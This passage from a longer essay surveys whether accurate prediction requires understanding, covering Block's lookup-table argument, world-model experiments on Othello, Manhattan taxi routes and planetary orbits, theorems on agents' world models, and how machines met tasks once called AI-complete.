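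It is harder to show that training on prediction guarantees any particular ability. Cao and Vempala make a serious attempt for recurrent networks, which process a text one token at a time and keep a running memory. Their main theorem is roughly that if a network has the lowest loss possible for its size, no small program can distinguish the *k*-token passages it produces from real ones. If such a program existed, one could lower the network's loss by reducing the probability of the passages the program flags, and a slightly larger network could do this by itself. So if a slightly larger network would not noticeably lower the loss, no such program exists.

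This is compatible with Cao and Vempala's result on factoring, even though a small program can check two factors by multiplying them, because their theorem allows the network a very long running time. The theorem keeps the network to a moderate size, but its limit on the time per passage grows even faster than 2ᵏ, so the network might take longer than the age of the universe to finish a passage of a few hundred tokens. The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of that size, which no practical training method ensures.

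Nagarajan and Bachmann argue that on some kinds of task, ordinary training fails to produce an accurate predictor. For example, suppose a maze has five corridors leading out from its centre, none of which branches, and each training text gives the maze followed by a 20-step route to the exit. During training, the model predicts every step after seeing the correct earlier steps. Once it has seen which corridor the route takes, it can easily predict the remaining 19 steps without learning to search the maze. If it never learns to find the right corridor, its loss is 2.3 bits on the first step and almost zero afterwards, an average of about 0.12 bits per step. On new mazes, it would choose the wrong corridor four times out of five.

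## Must a good predictor understand what it predicts?

The maze model predicts well on average without having learned to search a maze. Someone who accepts the necessity claim for prediction can answer that this model isn't good enough, and that a better predictor would have to understand mazes. Philosophers were already arguing about a similar claim for conversation in the 1980s. More recently, researchers have examined programs that predict board games, taxi routes and planetary orbits. Some contain an accurate model of what they predict, while others predict familiar cases well using rules that don't hold elsewhere.

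### Block's table of replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described how a machine could hold an hour-long typed conversation by looking up its replies in a table. A large team first lists every such conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

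Block's machine replies sensibly to anything, yet he says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever remark in advance and the machine only looks it up. He compares this to a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The person's moves are brilliant but are no evidence of skill at chess. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

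*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. One possible clue is that it can't discuss anything that happened after the team finished. Block had considered this and answered that a castaway who knows nothing of the last 25 years can still be intelligent.

Block also considered the objection that the list would be far too long. There are roughly 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If only 10¹⁵ of them make sense, an hour's conversation of 100 sentences could go in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. That is a good reply to anyone who defines intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, because a single imaginable counterexample refutes a definition. But the necessity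 claim matters mostly for machines that people could build, and the length of the list is important for those.

### Could the table fit in the universe?

Suppose each of the judge's remarks has 20 words. At about one bit per character, or five bits per word, a remark carries about 100 bits, so there are about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, likely remarks. The table must contain a reply to every sequence of remarks, and each further remark makes the table about 10³⁰ times larger.

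| Remarks by the judge | Words typed by the judge | Replies in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10³⁰ |
| 2 | 40 | 10⁶⁰ |
| 4 | 80 | 10¹²⁰ |
| 7 | 140 | 10²¹⁰ |

If a remark and its reply each take 100 bits, and a cubic centimetre of memory holds a trillion bits, a table with one reply to every possible remark would fill about 100,000 cubic kilometres.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, compared the size of such a table with the capacity of the universe. He assumed that the universe could store one bit in each volume about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, the smallest size with physical meaning, and rounded the total up generously to 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table of that size could cover only about 140 words of conversation, which take less than a minute to say. Even 10¹²⁰⁰ bits would cover only about 800 words, and 10¹²⁰ bits, a limit that physicists have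 derived from quantum gravity, couldn't hold the replies to four remarks.

A very large memory is also slow, because signals can't travel faster than light. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated that a table the size of the universe could keep up a conversation for 37 seconds if fetching a reply took no time. If the machine has to fetch its replies during the conversation, the limit is 27 seconds, and a larger universe wouldn't raise it. A memory with a radius of one mile and a trillion bits per cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

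A judge asks only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, though, and a small machine could store the replies to those if its builders knew them in advance. Shieber adds a statistical argument. Suppose a machine has sensible replies to at most half of all possible questions. If the judge chooses 100 at random, the machine has less than a 1 in 500 chance of answering more than 75 of them sensibly. With 1,000 questions and the same percentage pass mark, the chance is about 1 in 10²⁷. A pass is therefore strong evidence that the machine could also sensibly answer many questions the judge didn't ask, but only if the judge didn't choose questions that the builders had prepared for.

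Shieber claims only to have answered Block's objection, not to have proved that a machine that passes the Turing test is intelligent. Aaronson describes a similar reply to Searle's Chinese room, in which critics argued that a compact program could pass only if it had abstract concepts and could learn and reason. Aaronson finds this "extremely interesting" but is reluctant to take a position on whether understanding could depend on a program's size.

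Aaronson's caution seems right, because lookup and understanding aren't the only possibilities. A language model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, can store about a billion replies of 100 bits. It would need 10³⁰ replies to cover one remark of 20 words, so it can't be relying on lookup alone. But it could be using tricks, and Block suggested combining small tables with the methods of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitates a psychiatrist. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", the program finds the word "father" and prints a question about what else comes to mind when the person thinks of their father. We can't tell from a program's size whether it has a few thousand tricks or something better.

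### Memorisation, patchworks and general models

A program that predicts the answer to 17 × 24 could be doing any of the following:

- **Memorisation:** It has stored "17 × 24 = 408" and has no answer for a product that it never saw.
- **A patchwork:** It combines rules that each help with some cases. The last digit must be 8, because 7 × 4 = 28, and the answer must be close to 400. This leaves 398, 408 and 418 as candidates.
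- **A general model:** It carries out a procedure that works for any two numbers.

Researchers can rule out memorisation by testing the program on examples that weren't in its training data. It is harder to distinguish a patchwork from a general model, because both can do well on new examples that resemble the training data. Researchers therefore test unusual cases or look at the program's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input.

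The best-known early evidence for a general model came from the board game Othello, in which players place discs on 64 squares and turn over their opponent's discs. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it a board or the rules. Only about 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal. They also trained a model after removing every game that began with one particular move of the four possible opening moves. It still predicted legal moves in the removed games, so it can't have been repeating stored games.

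Li and colleagues then trained a second network, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations whether each square was empty, black or white, and it was usually right. On its own, this is weak evidence, because a powerful probe might be working out the board instead of reading it from the model. The same objection applies to the claim that Searle's waterfall plays chess. So they also edited the activations to match a board with one disc changed, and the model began to predict moves that were legal on the edited board. This is much better evidence, because it shows that the model was using the information. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a very simple probe is enough if it is trained to distinguish "my disc" from "their disc" instead of black from white.

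### A street map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, got a more negative result with taxi routes. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated shortest routes, shortest routes with noise added, and random walks between them. For each kind of route, they trained a model with GPT-2's design to predict each turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. The model for shortest routes had 89 million parameters and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

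The random-walk model predicted a legal turn 99% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a random guess is legal half the time at an intersection where four of the eight possible directions are open. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whether the predictions were consistent with a single map. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both, so a model with a coherent map should accept a continuation after both routes or after neither. A related test checks whether a model can distinguish two routes that allow different continuations. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) also uses this test.

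The models often failed such tests. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map that the generated routes implied, it looked little like Manhattan. The models also did much worse when the researchers forced the taxi to make detours. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models' maps were incoherent, which would make them patchworks.

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked for the map in the activations rather than in the routes (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026). They counted the intersections they could identify from the activations with at least 90% accuracy, and also ran the detour test.

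| Training routes | Intersections identified | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest, with noise | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 63.1% |

The random-walk model did have an accurate map and used it. In one test, Beckmann and colleagues waited until the taxi was one move from its destination, then edited the model's activations to put the taxi at a different intersection, also one move away but in another direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the correct move from the new position. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it 8% of the time when they used a random intersection instead.

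Beckmann and colleagues also explain how a model with a good map can produce routes that suggest a bad one. The model has to represent 4,516 intersections, and their patterns of activation overlap. When the signal for the taxi's position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become the strongest, and the model then makes a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. This happens mostly in unusual situations. A typical test ride began 32 moves from its destination, whereas training rides began about 9 moves away. When the researchers strengthened the position signal, the share of test rides with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. Success with detours rose only from 63% to 72%, so losing track of the position probably doesn't fully explain the failures on detours.

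This changes the verdict on the random-walk model but supports the original verdict on the other two. The training data seems to have made the difference. Random walks follow streets in many combinations, while a model trained only on shortest routes has no examples of what to do after a wrong turn. Size matters less, since a much smaller random-walk model succeeded on 78% of the rides with detours. The capacities also developed at different times in the training run that Beckmann and colleagues followed. The model first grouped intersections with the same legal turns, and only later distinguished the intersections within each group.

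In a sense, the random-walk model memorised Manhattan, since a map is a large collection of facts, but it stored streets rather than routes. A map of 4,516 intersections is enough to find a route between any of about 20 million pairs of starting points and destinations, most of which needn't appear in the training data. So whether a program "merely memorised" something depends on what it stored. Manhattan is a small world with fixed rules, and Beckmann and colleagues leave open what a model would need in a more complicated one.

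### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Physics offers a well-known example of accurate prediction without the underlying law. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the early 1600s, and his rules predict where a planet will be. Decades later, Isaac Newton explained them by a force between any two bodies,

F = G *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. The same law also covers falling apples, comets and the tides.

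Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts orbits, as Kepler's laws do, has also learned Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of planets' positions, and it accurately predicted later positions in new sequences. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet. If it already used masses, distances and velocities, it should have needed little extra training to find the right law. Instead, its predictions implied a different, nonsensical law of gravitation for each part of the data.

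Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned "piecemeal heuristics". They support this with a more general test, in which they give a model a small amount of data from a new task and see how it extrapolates. A model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should extrapolate according to the quantities that Newton's law uses, but this model did so only weakly.

The taxi models give some reason for caution, because a network can represent something accurately and still fail to use it in an unfamiliar task. Even so, the result is a problem for Sutskever's claim that predicting well means understanding the underlying reality. Newton's law would improve this model's predictions only where its heuristics give wrong positions, and on familiar orbits they rarely do. Training on a wider range of systems might make the law worth learning, as random walks made the map worth learning. On this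 evidence, the claim that accurate prediction requires understanding is false for familiar data, but more plausible for predictors that have to be accurate across very varied cases.

### Do capable agents need a model of their environment?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves something like the necessity claim for agents, systems that choose actions to reach goals. It shows that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have an internal model of the world. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of the world because the world is its own best model.

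The result depends on what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues mean a set of estimates of P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, any of which the agent can get to from any other, and its probabilities never change.
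- The agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions to choose from and never chooses at random.
- People can give the agent goals made up of as many as *n* steps in a fixed order, or a choice between several such sequences.
- On each of these goals, the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. The number δ is its failure rate.

Under these assumptions, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can work out every probability *P* in the environment with an error of at most

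√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof recovers probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes. The agent must press a red or a blue button and then push the door 100 times. If it pressed red, it succeeds when the door opens at most *k* times, and if it pressed blue, it succeeds when the door opens more than *k* times. A perfect agent presses blue when *k* is 69 or less and red when *k* is 70 or more, so we can infer the 70% from the value of *k* at which it switches.

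A less able agent sometimes presses the wrong button. If its failure rate is 50%, it can choose the less likely option only when that option is at least half as likely as the other. In this example, that can happen only for *k* from 68 to 71. With a failure rate of 90%, it can happen for *k* from 64 to 75, so the estimate is less precise.

The table gives the largest possible error for an event with a probability of one half. The theorem's general guarantee is looser, but it weakens in the same way.

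| Steps in the longest goals (*n*) | No failures | 50% failure rate | 90% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

An error bound of 0.71 guarantees nothing useful, because a guess of one half is never off by more than 0.5. The theorem therefore implies little about an agent that fails often unless the agent can pursue long goals. For single-step goals, the bound is empty. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at getting immediate results even though nothing about the probabilities can be worked out from its choices.

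Real agents fail at some goals more often than at others. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents that Richens and colleagues trained failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random, provided that their failure rate is below 50%. The limit is there because an agent that tosses a coin to decide between the red and blue buttons fails half the time, whatever the probabilities are, without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the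 original theorem assumed.

The procedure that extracts the probabilities is simple and contains no information about the environment, so it can't be doing the work itself. All the information has to come from the agent. But the agent needn't understand anything in Block's sense. A table that listed the best action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and one could extract a world model from it too. Richens and colleagues say themselves that they prove only that the model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. (Whether language models plan internally is a question for experiments.)

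A base model continues text instead of pursuing goals that people give it, so it isn't an agent of this kind. The theorem is more relevant to assistants that carry out long tasks, although their environments are neither finite nor unchanging. Even where it applies, it allows the agent to have learned little about rare events. If an accident has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the agent is perfect at goals of up to 51 steps, the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most about 0.006. That is six times the probability itself, so the agent could treat the accident as impossible and still be within the bound.

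## Did the tasks called AI-complete fall together?

Machines have taken more than a decade to master the tasks called AI-complete. If the tasks are AI-complete, machines should master them all at about the same time, because a machine that can do one can do the rest with little added work. Programs could read distorted words by 2014 and label photographs by 2015, but they didn't pass for people in five-minute conversations until 2025 or write most of a leading AI company's code until 2026. Specialised programs succeeded first. Since then one family of programs, large language models, has taken over many of the other tasks.

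### Chess

People linked chess to general intelligence long before anyone used the term "AI-complete". Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the earliest AI programs, suggested in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. A year earlier, Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within a decade.

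Douglas Hofstadter made a more definite claim about what requires general intelligence in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and he set a clear standard, which was beating everyone at chess. In a passage that Davis quotes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter speculates that no program that only plays chess will ever do this. He expects that the programs that can will be "programs of general intelligence", which may get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry.

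IBM's Deep Blue met the standard in May 1997, when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5. According to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the machine examined possible sequences of moves and scored the resulting positions with a formula that covered over 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. It had 480 special-purpose chips and examined 126 million positions a second on average. In three minutes it could check every line of play about twelve moves deep, counting each player's moves separately, and it followed forcing sequences further. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4 to 2 in 1996. Between the matches, the team more than doubled the number of chips and spent most of its time on the scoring formula, which was useful only for chess.

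Davis, a computer scientist writing between Kasparov's two matches against Deep Blue, listed easy questions the machine couldn't answer, such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right at a deeper level, because Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. Kasparov lost a year later, so that example no longer supported the point. Davis had allowed for a loss, and argued that a reasoner who can abstract is far more adaptable whatever happens in chess. That argument is plausible, but it is no longer about what chess requires.

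When a machine does the task, anyone who accepts a necessity claim can either credit the machine with the required ability or give up the claim. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a February 1996 report in The Spokesman-Review, shows Simon and Hofstadter choosing differently. Simon said, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking". Hofstadter gave up the claim: "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Davis's list makes Hofstadter's choice easier to defend. Simon also admitted that his forecast had been wrong about both the method and the date, since he hadn't expected computers to match people through brute force.

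### CAPTCHAs and photographs

In 2014, eleven years after von Ahn and colleagues published their definition of a hard AI problem, Google announced that its software could read the hardest distorted-text CAPTCHAs with 99.8% accuracy. Requiring two passes in a row, as von Ahn and colleagues had suggested, would no longer help, because a program this accurate would pass both times in 99.6% of cases. The stricter test would exclude more people than programs.

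Image recognition reached a human standard a year later. In the ImageNet test, a program gets five guesses at the main object in a photograph, from a list of 1,000 categories. Microsoft researchers reported in 2015 that their program was wrong on 4.9% of the photographs, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. The test requires much less than interpreting an image in Shapiro's broad sense, since a program that can only choose from a list of categories can't explain why the people in a photograph are laughing.

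### The Turing test

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran a Turing test in which each judge typed messages to a person and a program at the same time. After five minutes the judge had to say which was the person. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that 126 students and 158 people from an online research platform took part. The researchers gave some models only a short explanation of the test, and also gave others the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, Weizenbaum's 1966 program that imitates a psychiatrist.

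| Program | Persona | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

A perfect imitator would score 50%, because judges would have to guess. GPT-4.5's score of 73% means judges noticed a difference but usually drew the wrong conclusion from it. Mahoney pointed out something similar in 1999, that a machine that always gives the most common answer can seem more typical than a real person. LLaMa came closer to perfect imitation, since its score of 56% was statistically indistinguishable from 50%.

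The scores also don't rank the programs by ability. GPT-4o can write essays and computer programs, whereas ELIZA can only rearrange what people type, yet they scored about the same. GPT-4.5's score doubled when the researchers told it what sort of person to be. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen as saying that models can appear human but may be less able to "figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

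The judges could ask about anything, but they mostly made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings. They took typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person. Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". The conversion in Yampolskiy's proof would work only if judges asked hard questions, such as whether a contract is valid, and expected correct answers.

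Jones and Bergen then repeated the test with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations. Judges chose GPT-5 with a persona as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so it isn't clear whether the top score was lower because of the longer conversations or the different model.

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. The test had no time limit, and judges at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand took about 14 minutes on average. They correctly identified the program in 36 of 37 games. But the program was GPT-4-Turbo, a much older model, and its instructions asked for formal language with frequent grammatical errors. A change of instructions had raised GPT-4.5's result from 36% to 73%, so one failure with one set of instructions is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

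Temtsin and colleagues also ran the comparison that Turing proposed in 1950, in which a man pretends to be a woman. On their interpretation, a machine passes if judges are wrong about it as often as they are about the man. Judges in this game were wrong 21 times out of 37 (57%). GPT-5's 59% in the fifteen-minute test is about the same, although that test had different participants and a time limit.

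Turing made forecasts for two different standards. In 1950 he expected that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. About 25 years later than he predicted, judges were right only 27% of the time with GPT-4.5, far below that limit. Temtsin and colleagues stress that Turing offered the 70% figure as a prediction, not as the standard for passing. In 1952 he said it would take "at least 100 years" for a machine to pass his test.

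A judge can fail to tell a program's text from a person's because the texts match or because the judge misses the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated these explanations by using programs as judges too. In their main comparison, people and GPT-5 answered questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. The researchers kept only correct answers and showed each judge one by a person and one by GPT-5. They scored how well judges told the two answers apart on a scale where 0 means guessing. Human judges scored 0.77 when asked to pick out the AI's answer and 0.27 when asked for the person's. GPT-5, as a judge, scored about 2 on both tasks.

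A simple statistical model that used features such as typing errors and punctuation could identify the source 92.5% of the time. Human judges still paid a lot of attention to length, which had given away GPT-4's answers but no longer distinguished GPT-5's. Fooling ordinary judges is therefore a much lower standard than matching human text. But nobody asked GPT-5 to imitate a person in this study, and a persona that included typing errors would have hidden one of the best clues. The study also used single answers rather than conversations, so it doesn't show that an expert would have caught GPT-4.5 in Jones and Bergen's test.

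### Programming, mathematics and driving

AI programming is now judged against professional work. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, October 2026) reports, citing the company's securities filing, that its model Claude wrote over 90% of that month's code contributions. Engineers increasingly direct and review the code instead of writing it. Yampolskiy's definition of programming included working out what an assignment leaves unstated, and the engineers may still be doing part of that.

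METR, which tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By January 2026, when AXRP interviewed a METR researcher in *47* (2026), the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 50 minutes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026), METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

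These are mostly software tasks, and a 50% success rate is a modest standard. If its failures were independent, a model would complete three such tasks in a row without help only one time in eight. The steady growth also fits poorly with the idea that a machine solves an AI-complete task by crossing a threshold, because no point on the curve marks where general intelligence begins.

Mathematics belongs on the list if Shapiro was right to count problem solving as AI-complete. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching through cases, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, a slightly smaller share than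 in human work.

Driving is further from being solved. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But on November 11 California barred them from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt, and its cars still give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. As with translation, a system can do very well on average and still make mistakes that few people would make.

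The table gives the record so far, including two tasks from the discussion of translation.

| Task | Year | Standard reached | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted-text CAPTCHAs | 2014 | 99.8% accuracy on the hardest puzzles | Other kinds of image |
| Labelling photographs | 2015 | 4.9% errors, against 5.1% for a trained person | Explaining a scene |
| Winograd schemas | 2019 | 90% correct | Other commonsense reasoning |
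| Translation | 2025 | Level with professionals or better in 10 of 15 language pairs | Reliability on rare, difficult sentences |
| Conversation | 2025 | Judges preferred the model to a real person after five minutes | Expert judges with unlimited time |
| Programming | 2026 | Over 90% of one company's code contributions | Work without human direction |
| Mathematics | 2026 | 32 of 100 leading problems resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results | The problems still open |
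| Driving | 2026 | 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable drivers | Some unusual situations on freeways |

### Were the tasks ever AI-complete?

One explanation for this record is that the tasks were never AI-complete. This is clearly right for CAPTCHAs and for labelling photographs, since the programs that succeeded could do almost nothing else. Translation models with 7 billion parameters are similar evidence that translating as well as an average professional is not AI-complete. But if the tasks were unrelated, we would expect each to need its own program, and many of them no longer need one.

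Another explanation is that machines solved only easier versions of the tasks. The last column of the table supports this, and the Turing test is the best example, because ordinary judges making small talk use very little of the test's generality. But a defender of an AI-completeness claim can always describe a harder version after the fact, so it is fairer to use standards that people set in advance. Machines have met Hofstadter's standard for chess, Turing's five-minute forecast and, in most of the language pairs tested, Bar-Hillel's standard of an average qualified translator. The Jargon File's standard, a system that understands and speaks a language "as well as a human", is too vague to settle.

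Completeness arguments may also have been partly right. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, an American Scientist essay written around 2011, lists programs that planned routes, recognised faces, transcribed voicemail, translated documents and played chess, but expresses doubt that these "clever gadgets" add up to a thinking machine. Each gadget was a separate program then, whereas a single general-purpose model can now translate a letter, describe a photograph, write a program and explain a chess position. Users switch between these tasks by typing a different request, which is close to the "little added work" in the sufficiency claim.

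However, this doesn't show that the tasks reduce to each other. Developers train these models on text about every subject and then often train them further on particular skills such as programming. The models may succeed at many tasks because the tasks draw on the same knowledge and skills, or because the training covers them all. A better test of completeness would be to train a model on one task alone and see whether it could do the others. The small chess models that learned only from records of games did nothing but play chess, though they played well below the champion's standard.

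The pattern fits Mahoney's version of the argument best, because he limited it to tasks that consist of reading and writing text. Language models now do well at conversation, translation, programming and mathematics, all of which people can do in writing. Driving, which Mahoney's argument doesn't cover, has needed separate engineering. But even the written tasks weren't solved at the same time. Seven years passed between the solution of the Winograd schemas and the wave of mathematical results, and GPT-4o could already write programs when judges found it no more convincing as a human than ELIZA.

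### The AI effect

Many AI researchers complain of the "AI effect", in which critics redefine intelligence whenever a machine succeeds at something. Hofstadter's own book contains the best-known version, which he credits to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Hofstadter's change of mind about chess looks like an example. In 1996 he still held that music and literature require a soul. In the same newspaper report, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be and suggested the board game go, which another specialised program, AlphaGo, mastered in 2016.

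The reply is that people sometimes learn from a machine's success that a task needed less than they had thought. Hofstadter made a claim that could turn out false and dropped it when it did, as anyone should with a failed hypothesis. The charge is fairer against someone who keeps the claim but raises the standard each time a machine meets it.

It is also fair against people who deny that a machine is intelligent because they can see how it works. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) answers critics who said Deep Blue only searched "blindly". Any real explanation of intelligence, McDermott argues, must break it down into steps that aren't intelligent themselves, just as individual neurons aren't. Suppose grandmasters compare each position with 10,000 they have studied. People would call this insight because the grandmasters aren't aware of the comparisons, but a computer that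 made the same comparisons would look as blind as Deep Blue.

McDermott and Hofstadter used the same analogy for opposite purposes. Hofstadter said that a machine can play chess without deep thought, just as you can fly without flapping your wings. McDermott said that denying Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying an aeroplane really flies because its wings don't flap. The analogy can't settle their disagreement, because they agree about what the machine does and disagree about whether "thinking" refers to the result or the method.

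McDermott had a different reason for thinking Deep Blue at most "a little bit" intelligent. It could do only one thing, and couldn't pick up a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. Breadth is a better criterion than method because critics can state it in advance and check it by watching what the system does. Dismissing Deep Blue for lack of breadth was reasonable in 1997, but the objection is much weaker against the language models of 2026, which can discuss the game, explain checkmate and answer Davis's question about the bishop.

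## Can a completeness argument tell which capabilities come first?

Even if an ideal predictor would have every ability that people show in writing, that doesn't determine the order in which real models acquire those abilities. The order depends on how strongly training rewards each ability, how hard the ability is to learn, and what kind of network is learning it. A completeness argument limits the timing only if it includes a usable reduction. If task B reduces to task A reliably and with little extra work, the ability to do B can't arrive much later than the ability to do A. The current dispute over whether AI can do serious research on AI safety before it becomes dangerous depends on such a timing claim, but neither side has a reduction.

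### Why the ideal predictor fixes no path

A model's average loss adds together the effects of very different skills. Suppose that knowing where commas go saves 0.1 bits on one token in ten, while a hard calculation saves 10 bits on one token in 10,000. The reductions in average loss are:

- commas: 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.01 bits per token
- calculation: 10 × 1/10,000 = 0.001 bits per token

Saving 10 bits means raising the probability of the right token from about 1 in 1,000 to nearly 1. On tokens that depend on the calculation, this turns a wild guess into an answer, but it lowers the average loss only a tenth as much as learning to predict commas does.

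A model whose loss is 0.001 bits above the ideal could therefore have every skill except the calculation. Another model with the same loss could do the calculation perfectly but give slightly wrong probabilities everywhere else. An argument about what the ideal predictor can do applies equally to both models, so we can't use it to predict which one training will produce. The missing skill may also be the one a user needs most. An engineer who asks a model how much weight a beam can carry needs a correct calculation more than correct punctuation.

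### Learning the most useful skills first

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) develops a theory of the order in which models learn. It assumes that a network's abilities consist of separate units, called quanta, each of which the network has either learned or not. A quantum might be a single fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. The theory also assumes that networks learn the most useful quanta first, and that the *k*th most common one helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/*k*¹⁺ᵅ, where α is positive.

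If every quantum saves the same number of bits when it helps, the loss of a network that has learned the first *n* quanta exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to *n*⁻ᵅ. The loss curve would then average over many small jumps, which would explain why developers see it fall smoothly as models grow even though particular abilities can appear suddenly.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data with 500 subtasks. Each input contained a subtask label and 100 binary digits, and the network had to determine whether the number of 1s among three digits specific to that subtask was odd or even. Some subtasks appeared much more often than others, and networks learned the subtasks roughly from most to least frequent. They learned each one abruptly, while the total loss fell smoothly.

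The researchers then examined a family of language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, and estimated α at 0.083. With that value, the most common skill helps about 1,800 times as often as the 1,000th most common. If a network needs the same number of examples to learn each skill, it needs about 1,800 times as much text to learn the rarer one. The extra text has to be new. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to repeated text, and assumes that repeated passes "do not create new rare skills".

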